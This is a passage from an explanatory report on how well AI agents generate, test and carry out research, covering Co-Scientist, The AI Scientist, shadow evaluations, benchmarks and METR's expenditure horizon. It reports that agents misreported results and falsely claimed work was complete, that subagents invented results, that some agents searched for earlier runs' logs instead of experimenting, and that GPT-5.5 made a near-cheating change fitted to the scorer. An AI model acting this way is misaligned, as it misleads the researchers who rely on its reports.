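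Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. On a set from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems the researchers could judge. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

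Other researchers think the result depends on how the training works. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its base. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, sets out both positions and calls the success of reinforcement learning "highly contingent". It says training mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since a reward can strengthen an approach only after the model has succeeded with it at least once, which can happen on problems near that limit but not on hopeless ones.

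Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 publicly released models and split each one's gain over an earlier model into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly more reliably, and solving problems the earlier model had failed in all eight attempts. With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. By resampling or reading the solutions, Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only about five of these successes (3.5%) held up.

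These 20 models had all learned long-form reasoning before the reinforcement learning that Yang studied, so earlier training may already have extended the range of problems they could solve. Eight attempts is also a small sample, since a base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail all eight 92% of the time. But a small sample would make new abilities look more common than they are, so it strengthens Yang's conclusion.

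The difference between a base model and its trained version can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually does, produced about a third of the gain.

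The combination also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. It takes more compute because both models run at every step. Still, the result suggests that a discovery system with a large compute budget should not automatically use the model with the best single-attempt accuracy.

For discovery, whether training creates a new ability or makes a rare one more common matters less than how much compute each success takes. Training that makes a success a million times more likely may add nothing new in principle, but it can make an otherwise impractical problem solvable with the compute available. The studies above also can't rule out larger effects at the frontier, because their models have at most 32 billion parameters and companies can train much larger models for longer.

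Stronger models, worked examples from a better teacher, hints from experts, and evaluators that score intermediate steps can each make it feasible to find an idea by sampling.

### The price of each test

Writing and testing each candidate both take compute, and testing can take most of it even when no candidate needs a training run.

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured the "tax" on agents that try to improve themselves between tasks, meaning the number of tokens they use on changing themselves, including testing those changes. The agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna to work through 105 changes to software projects and 89 command-line tasks. They changed only their notes, skills or harness, and the models' weights stayed fixed.

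Testing accounted for 74.8% of the tokens used for self-improvement in a system called Meta-Harness, 78.1% in EvoSkill and 93.6% in RRSI. It accounted for roughly 48% to 61% of all tokens, including those used for the tasks themselves. Most of the testing consisted of rerunning the agent on earlier tasks to compare old and new versions.

A much simpler method did at least as well. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from its failures and revised a short note for its future self, without testing the note. Across both models and both sets of tasks, this matched or beat the accuracy of the three expensive systems and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. The results for DeepSeek on the command-line tasks were:

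| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for the tasks (millions) | Tokens for self-improvement (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| Short note | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 | 418 |

An improvement that takes many tokens to develop could still save tokens overall if it is used for long enough. On the tasks themselves, Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens than the short note. If it stopped changing and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would make up for the extra tokens used to develop it after about 1,700 tasks, but this test had only 89. The experiment also covered only two models and one ordering of the command-line tasks, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance.

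In research on training methods, each test may be a training run, so costs grow much faster. Suppose a full test costs $1,000 and 10 out of 1,000 ideas are good. Testing all of them costs $1 million, or $100,000 per good idea. If a $5 trial first screened every idea, passing 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, 107 would remain for the full test. The search would then find eight good ideas for about $112,000 in total, or $14,000 each.

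This saving depends on how well the cheap trial separates good ideas from bad ones. If it passed half of the bad ideas, 503 ideas would need the full test and the total would be about $508,000. Skipping the full test would bring back the false-acceptance problem, because 99 of the 107 ideas that passed the better trial would be bad.

Some systems skip some testing. 虎嗅网 describes ELITE, a coding agent that writes several modified versions of itself, reads their code and merges the compatible changes, without scoring each version on tasks. Its score on a software benchmark rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that test their versions reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. A search can also stop as soon as the evaluator accepts a candidate. In Iyengar's programming tests, this saved 5% to 25% of the budget at about the same success rate.

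### Signs and remedies

One search can run into several of these limits at once. Plotting coverage, final accuracy and total cost separately helps to tell them apart:

| Limit | Sign in the scaling curve | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect evaluator | Coverage keeps rising, but the accuracy of submitted answers levels off, or scores jump and then fail a stricter check | Hidden tests, stricter thresholds, audits of top candidates, machine-checked proof |
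| Lack of variety | The best score levels off while new candidates repeat old ideas, and rises again after a change of prompt or model | Different prompts, thinking languages or models, and training for variety |
| Lack of reach | Some problems stay at zero successes however many samples the model draws | A stronger model, distillation, expert hints, scores for partial progress |
| Cost of testing | Results still improve with each batch of candidates, but hardly at all per dollar | Cheap trials before full tests, early stopping, fewer but better candidates |

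## How good are machine-generated ideas that have no cheap test?

Most research questions don't come with an evaluator. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents one such question. Some AI models make predictions from tables, such as patient records, and become less accurate when new records differ from the old ones. The agents had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, without access to the correct answers for the new records.

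A program can measure how often such an alarm is right on a given dataset. But a researcher also has to decide which datasets make a fair test, which rival methods to compare, and whether a failed attempt means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. Each serious attempt takes days or weeks, and experts may disagree about whether the result is worth publishing. Even if it is easy to generate a thousand ideas, there is only time to try a few, so someone has to choose which ones.

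### Ratings before and after the experiment

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas from a language model and from experts. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote ideas, and reviewers rated these and the model's ideas without knowing the source of each. The reviewers judged the model's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' (p < 0.05) and slightly less feasible.

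*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or one in 20, were distinct.

An idea can seem novel because nobody has thought of it, or because people thought of it and saw that it wouldn't work. To find out what the ratings were worth, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from the model or from other experts. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. The average ratings, on ten-point scales, changed as follows:

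| Rating | Change for the model's ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 and 4.83 respectively. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78. This final difference is not statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that the model's lead disappeared than that the experts' ideas were better.

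Si and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the people doing the projects had spoiled the model's ideas by altering them or by using a different kind of evaluation. Reviewers of a proposal often have to guess how an experiment will turn out, and they apparently guessed more optimistically for the model's proposals. Reviewers of a finished paper can see the results, and they also hold it to a higher standard of rigour.

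The model dates from 2024 and is far behind current ones. Better models may not fix the problem with the ratings, because they could also write more persuasive proposals for ideas that don't work. Testing ideas properly also takes a lot of labor. The study's 43 projects took at least 4,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and testing all 200 distinct ideas on a single topic in the same way would take about ten years.

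### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses a lot of inference compute to improve ideas before anyone tests them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a group of agents that all run on Gemini 2.0. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) presented the system as a partner for researchers in the life sciences and other fields.

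A scientist writes a research goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a type of leukaemia. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, and another reviews them for errors and checks whether they are already known. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs. Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the most successful ones, and its new versions compete against the originals. Another looks for faults that keep coming up in the reviews and adds warnings about them to the other agents' prompts.

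The tournament uses Elo ratings. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. After each match, A's rating changes by K · (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and K scales the change, so an unexpected win adds more points than an expected one.

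Gemini picks the winner between competing hypotheses. It simulates a scientific debate over several turns for highly rated hypotheses and makes a single comparison for the others. The Elo rating therefore measures how often Gemini picks a hypothesis over its competitors.

Gottweis and colleagues divided each run's hypotheses into ten groups by when the system wrote them. Across 203 research goals, both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's ratings overtook those of several other language models and of the "best guess" answers from the experts who had set the goals. The ratings showed no sign of levelling off.

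The curve would look the same if later hypotheses were merely more persuasive to Gemini. This could happen because the system passes the judge's criticisms back to the agents that write the hypotheses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models' reviews of papers focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than experts' reviews do. A tournament with such a judge could favour careful but unoriginal proposals.

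Gottweis and colleagues tested the rating on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions. So a high rating is some evidence that an answer is correct, at least for questions whose answers are already known.

Human experts were less impressed than the Elo ratings suggest. On 11 of the biomedical goals, they ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 without knowing which system wrote each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5.

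The system also needs web search to recognise old ideas. The reviewing agent gave hypotheses from existing papers an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

### Results from the laboratory

Experiments on cells provide stronger evidence. Most of the tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists looked through 30 of the system's top-ranked suggestions and picked five existing drugs to test. In a further round, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and experts chose three. The system also proposed combinations of drugs, and a separate project looked for ways to treat liver scarring:

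| Tested | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Single drugs, some with earlier supporting evidence | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Single drugs without such evidence | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drug combinations | 7 | 2 were synergistic in both cell lines tested |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | Drugs against 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

Four of the eight single drugs worked, although a caption in the paper describes all the system's hypotheses as verified. To judge that result, we would need to know how often drugs that oncologists chose without the system would have worked.

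The results for KIRA6, the one success among the three new suggestions, are also mixed. It inhibited one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, far below the 180 nanomolar needed to inhibit non-leukaemia cells. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to affect them would also harm the non-leukaemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues stress that even a strong result in cells doesn't mean a drug will help patients.

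In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that these pieces attach themselves to the tails of different viruses. This is an impressive rediscovery, but the researchers knew the question had an answer, and a system exploring on its own would also have to find such a question.

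Experts spent less than an hour writing the goal for the leukaemia work and about three hours choosing which suggestions to test. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse, intend a scientist to stay involved. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against treating a hypothesis that is ready to test as a discovery.

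Google has since connected Co-Scientist more closely to experiments. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues linked it to a partly automated reactor and had it design a safer way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin layered materials. The reactor produced a layered material that shared important structural features with the intended one.

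### Predicting which ideas will work

If a model could accurately predict the results of experiments, researchers could generate thousands of ideas and test only those predicted to work best. The predictions would partly substitute for a cheap test.

Gottweis and colleagues measured how well Co-Scientist's reviews identified correct hypotheses in a dataset they had built. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct hypothesis scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.521 at first and 0.597 after the system added its summary of recurring faults to the reviewer's prompt.

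Suppose that 10% of a large set of hypotheses are correct and a laboratory can test only the top-scoring tenth. If the scores of correct and incorrect hypotheses follow normal distributions with the same spread, about 16% of the tested hypotheses would be correct at an AUC of 0.597, compared with 10% if the laboratory chose at random. At an AUC of 0.9, about 56% would be correct.

Even the weak predictor would reduce the testing time needed for each success by more than a third, which could matter if every test takes 100 hours. But it is far too weak to replace the test. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists models that predict experimental outcomes, and systems that use those outcomes to improve the next idea, as open problems. The statistical model in *Large Discovery Models* had an easier task because it could learn from the measured scores of similar candidates, whereas a proposal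 for a new kind of training method may have no close precedents.

People aren't reliable predictors either. The expert reviewers in the first of the two Stanford studies had expected the model's ideas to be more effective.

### The AI Scientist and peer review

Another way to judge an idea is to have an AI system carry it out and submit the resulting paper to reviewers. The Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners released the first version of The AI Scientist in 2024 and an improved one in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, covers both versions.

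The system proposes machine learning ideas and discards any that are too close to existing papers. It then writes code, runs experiments in a tree search, plots the results and writes a paper. The search first gets a basic version working, then tunes it, runs the main experiments, and finally tests the effect of removing one component at a time. A language model picks the best version from each stage as the starting point for the next.

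With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. The team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference.

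The system wrote each paper without human edits, but people chose the most promising outputs at every stage. Lu and colleagues argue that this only saved money, because the system would have produced the same papers anyway, among many others. They are right that the papers would have existed, but someone would still have had to find them. The faults they list include underdeveloped ideas, code that implements the idea incorrectly, weak experimental methods, repeated figures and inaccurate citations.

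Acceptance by reviewers is also a noisy measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many generated papers and publicise only the successes, although Lu and colleagues reported all three of their submissions.

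To measure quality on a larger scale, Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer. Its scores for The AI Scientist's papers rose with newer models and with more experiments per paper. On real conference submissions from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in a NeurIPS study.

The automated reviewer approved 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. If 10% of an AI system's papers deserved acceptance, these error rates would mean that about 15% of the papers the automated reviewer approved deserved it, compared with 24% of those the human reviewers approved. This comparison is rough because the automated and human reviewers assessed different papers, all written by people. But such a lenient reviewer is not much use for finding the few good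 papers among thousands.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted more demanding judges than workshop reviewers, so they used what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's own authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the accuracy alarm for models that work with tables. The other asked whether it is possible to split a language model's "persona", its stable style of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days through OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had a $3,000 budget for model calls, separate credits for running experiments on GPUs, and full web access.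 It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

On the personas question, the agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", with little justification. It trained models on text typical of each trait and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that this may be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not its persona has changed in any deeper way.

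On the alarm question, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead recommended a simpler alarm, which Nguyen said was essentially an existing method. The alarm's AUC fell from 0.76 on artificial changes in the data to 0.60 on real ones.

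In the logs, both agents started with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when a quick test of the first gave some positive results. The other agent considered six approaches to the alarm and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data. It never looked for a new approach, though it had 110 hours left before the original deadline.

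*AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model calls, less than half of what each had for that purpose. A larger inference budget can't help agents that don't spend the one they have, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome.

The agents made poor use of good advice. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train better research agents. These two papers aren't enough to show whether they can, because a reviewer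 that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

The engineering went much better. The agents set up machines, fixed failures, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People intervened only a few times, for example to fix a bug in the harness and to ask for clearer writing. One result also interested Africa. Earlier work had found that training a model on harmful answers to narrow questions can make it behave badly in general, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

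### How far the shadow evaluations generalise

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could succeed on 78% of such questions would still fail on both about 5% of the time. The reviewers also knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed them to exaggerate negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others could check their interpretation.

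A weak harness could also have held the model back, so the team repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier runs by finding a dataset with real changes in it. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its final method properly. It again failed to make a new contribution.

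Stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They couldn't use Fable 5 for the first study because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

Some evidence on newer models comes from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 submissions in three stages: research integrity, completeness, and whether the work would satisfy a scientist in the field. A submission had to meet every criterion in a stage to pass it. Only 21 passed the integrity stage, and none passed all three.

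The paper didn't match its code in 90 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 falsely claimed that some work was complete. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation in their agents' papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. Careful checking may therefore remove many of these errors without making the research more original.

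Even a paper with a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 independent criteria would have only a 22% chance of meeting them all. When the benchmark also counted submissions that came close, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 4 of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 3 each, and Claude Fable 5 on 2. The other five agents still succeeded on none. The newer models are better at this kind of work, but the judge was an AI model, and one of the agents it graded ran on that same model.

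It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that frontier development may rely largely on improving well-defined measures, which agents do much better than open-ended research. Clark's account of AI progress as mostly scaling and repair work would support this view.

### Finding the rules of an invented world

The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on hypotheses after weak experiments. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, tests more directly whether agents can learn from experiments. It contains five virtual worlds based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from real-world laws, so a model can't succeed by remembering textbooks.

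The agent, called Albert, has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours per world. It explores, proposes several hypotheses, chooses one, tests it and repeats the cycle until it submits a theory. Language models then count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. In each of the other three worlds, neither model found more than three rules, and there were some rules that no tested model found. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules. Newer models did much better than those released six months earlier. These results are evidence that language models can do more than restate rules they have already seen, though the new rules may still resemble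 familiar ones in form.

In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha isolated the runs from one another.

The scoring is generous. Each model gets three runs per world, and only the best one counts. False rules carry no penalty, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one with only the three true rules. A scientist given the five-rule theory would have to work out which three rules were true, and each check could take weeks in a real laboratory. Rowstron and Chadha want to penalise false rules in future versions.

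## What have agents achieved on AI research tasks, and at what cost compared with people?

Agents do better on research tasks that come with a score, and some tasks in AI development have one. In 2026, several groups had agents work alone on such tasks for hours or days.

### What the agents found

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a loop in which a coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for about five minutes on one H100 chip, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, about 3% of the total.

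Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the agent adjusted the constants of the optimizer (the rule that updates a model's weights during training) and added a multiplier to one of the model's normalisation steps. The agent also changed the random seed, which can't improve the method, so at least a little of the measured gain was luck. Karpathy called the improvements real but not ground-breaking.

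The agent found the 20 changes using a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, where they still worked and their effects added up. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute multiplier of about 1.12. Many tricks don't carry over even to a model twice as deep, but that is a small increase in scale compared with moving to a commercial model.

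Other agents later did better on the same task. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a June 2026 report by Recursive, a company that builds research agents, gives a prediction error of 0.9109 bits per byte, down from the previous best of 0.9372. Training would reach the previous best about 1.3 times as fast.

AutoTTS improves how a model uses compute after training. A model can write many solutions to a mathematics problem and take the most common answer, but writing 64 full solutions is wasteful if the first ten agree. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write rules for when to start another solution, continue one, check which answer it is heading towards, drop it, or stop altogether.

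Testing such a rule normally means running the model again. Zheng and colleagues instead recorded 128 solutions to every problem in advance, along with the answer each would have given after every 500 tokens. The agent could then replay any new rule on the recordings at almost no cost. Five rounds of search took 160 minutes and cost $39.90. Judging by the average solution lengths in the paper, the recordings for the search contained roughly 230 million tokens.

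The agent searched on one year's problems from a mathematics competition, using four Qwen3 models. The results below are averages over two other sets of problems. The older rule, which people wrote, draws solutions one at a time and stops once enough of them agree:

| Model size (parameters) | Majority of 64 solutions | Older stopping rule | AutoTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.2% (914,000 tokens) | 23.2% (617,000) | 24.6% (481,000) |
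| 1.7 billion | 34.3% (1,094,000) | 34.3% (594,000) | 40.6% (646,000) |
| 4 billion | 60.1% (1,128,000) | 60.2% (333,000) | 60.5% (649,000) |
| 8 billion | 62.8% (1,196,000) | 62.8% (486,000) | 62.7% (711,000) |

AutoTTS was clearly better than anything people had written on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but that advantage had disappeared by 8 billion parameters. On the largest model, it matched the majority vote with 41% fewer tokens, but the older human-written rule saved even more.

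People also had to constrain the agent's search. Its early rules had up to ten adjustable settings, which it tuned too closely to the practice problems, so Zheng and colleagues made it control everything with a single setting. Without that restriction, average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%.

In Weco's eight-day AIDE² project, an outer agent rewrote an inner agent's harness. According to the technology site Noqta, the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and changed the inner agent's search policy, prompts and safeguards. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, so the budget would cover more trials. The outer agent kept a change only if the new version beat the previous best on a varied set of tasks, which happened seven times in 100 steps.

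The gain from AIDE² would improve a larger model only indirectly, if the better agent found a better way to train one. A rule that keeps every new high score also keeps scores that come from luck or from exploiting the scorer, so results on new tasks measure the gain more reliably than scores from the search.

The largest number comes from Anthropic's recurring test, in which models speed up training code. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The test runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training. Code that already runs close to the limits of its hardware can't become 52 times faster. The test is more useful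 for showing how much models have improved from one to the next.

### Small budgets and large ones

Anthropic's comparison gives only one data point for people, a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours, so we can't tell how far a person would get in a month. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024, was an early attempt to measure agents and human experts over a range of budgets. In the curves METR draws on, agents do better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones. The same is true in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents reproduce published AI papers.

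Cunningham (2026) suggests a reason in *Expenditure on Agents*. Usually, an agent either can do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at any price. Increasing an agent's budget therefore produces many cheap results at first and then very few.

RE-Bench counted the cost of labour and model calls but left out the compute for experiments, which is a large part of the cost of frontier research. Its tasks were also new to everyone, and an agent that does well on a new problem, where textbook methods still help, may be unable to further improve code that experts have worked on for years.

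### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon on an optimisation problem, which is the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500 spent, while an agent improves it by 2% with the first $5,000 and hardly at all after that. Both reach 2% at $5,000, so the agent's horizon is $5,000. With $10,000, people would reach 4% and the agent would still be at about 2%.

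METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, so they had already found the easy gains. The contest has some relevance to larger models, since developers now use Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented for it, to train models with up to a trillion parameters.

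METR first estimated what human progress costs. It interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster. They recalled spending about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1%, mostly on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model estimated 10 hours per 1%, but it had underestimated the effort behind the six known records, and correcting for this raised the figure to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 per 1%.

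The true cost could be a good deal higher, because the estimate leaves out the work of researchers whose papers the contestants borrowed from. One contestant also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which would add about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records. Compute costs matter much less, since each contestant had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records.

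The cost per 1% also depends on the starting point. In the early months, when contestants mostly adopted known techniques, 1% cost only about $200 in labour.

### What $10,000 bought

METR then ran agents with six models, starting from a March 2026 record that takes about 86 seconds to train. Each agent had up to five days, $10,000 and 32 H100 chips. The agents ran many experiments, which accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

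Training times and accuracy vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look better by luck. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported progress, but the reruns confirmed none of it, so these two older models have a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated price, people would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000.

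METR also worked out the horizons with other assumptions about human costs:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost the order of the two models reverses. METR's estimate is based on two people's memories and a language model's guesses, so the dollar figures are very rough. The gain of 1% to 1.5% doesn't depend on that estimate, and is about what one or two successful human contributions achieve.

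The contest's maintainer told METR that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent made after studying its own training logs and noticing where time was going. Opus 4.8 also had the good idea of giving a larger share of the training to the final stage, where the model reads longer texts.

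Most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions, largely by varying the same few numbers. The maintainer thought that such changes would be less useful for other models. Some were also close to cheating. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the error was within 0.001 of the target. The maintainer would have rejected this change because it was so closely tailored to that one target.

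### How far to trust the comparison

METR thinks its harness was inefficient. The agents always had 32 chips available and used them freely, while human contestants mostly experimented on one. But cheaper experiments wouldn't raise the horizons much, because an agent's horizon can't exceed what people would charge to achieve its entire gain. For Opus 4.8, that limit is 1.5 × $2,500, or $3,750, only slightly more than METR's estimate of $3,300.

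A harness that helped agents find better ideas would make a bigger difference. Recursive reports that its system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8%. It started from a faster record than METR's agents did and still gained about twice as much. At METR's price for human work, that gain would cost about $6,900. We can't calculate the system's horizon without knowing what Recursive spent, but METR's agents clearly hadn't found every improvement that agents could find.

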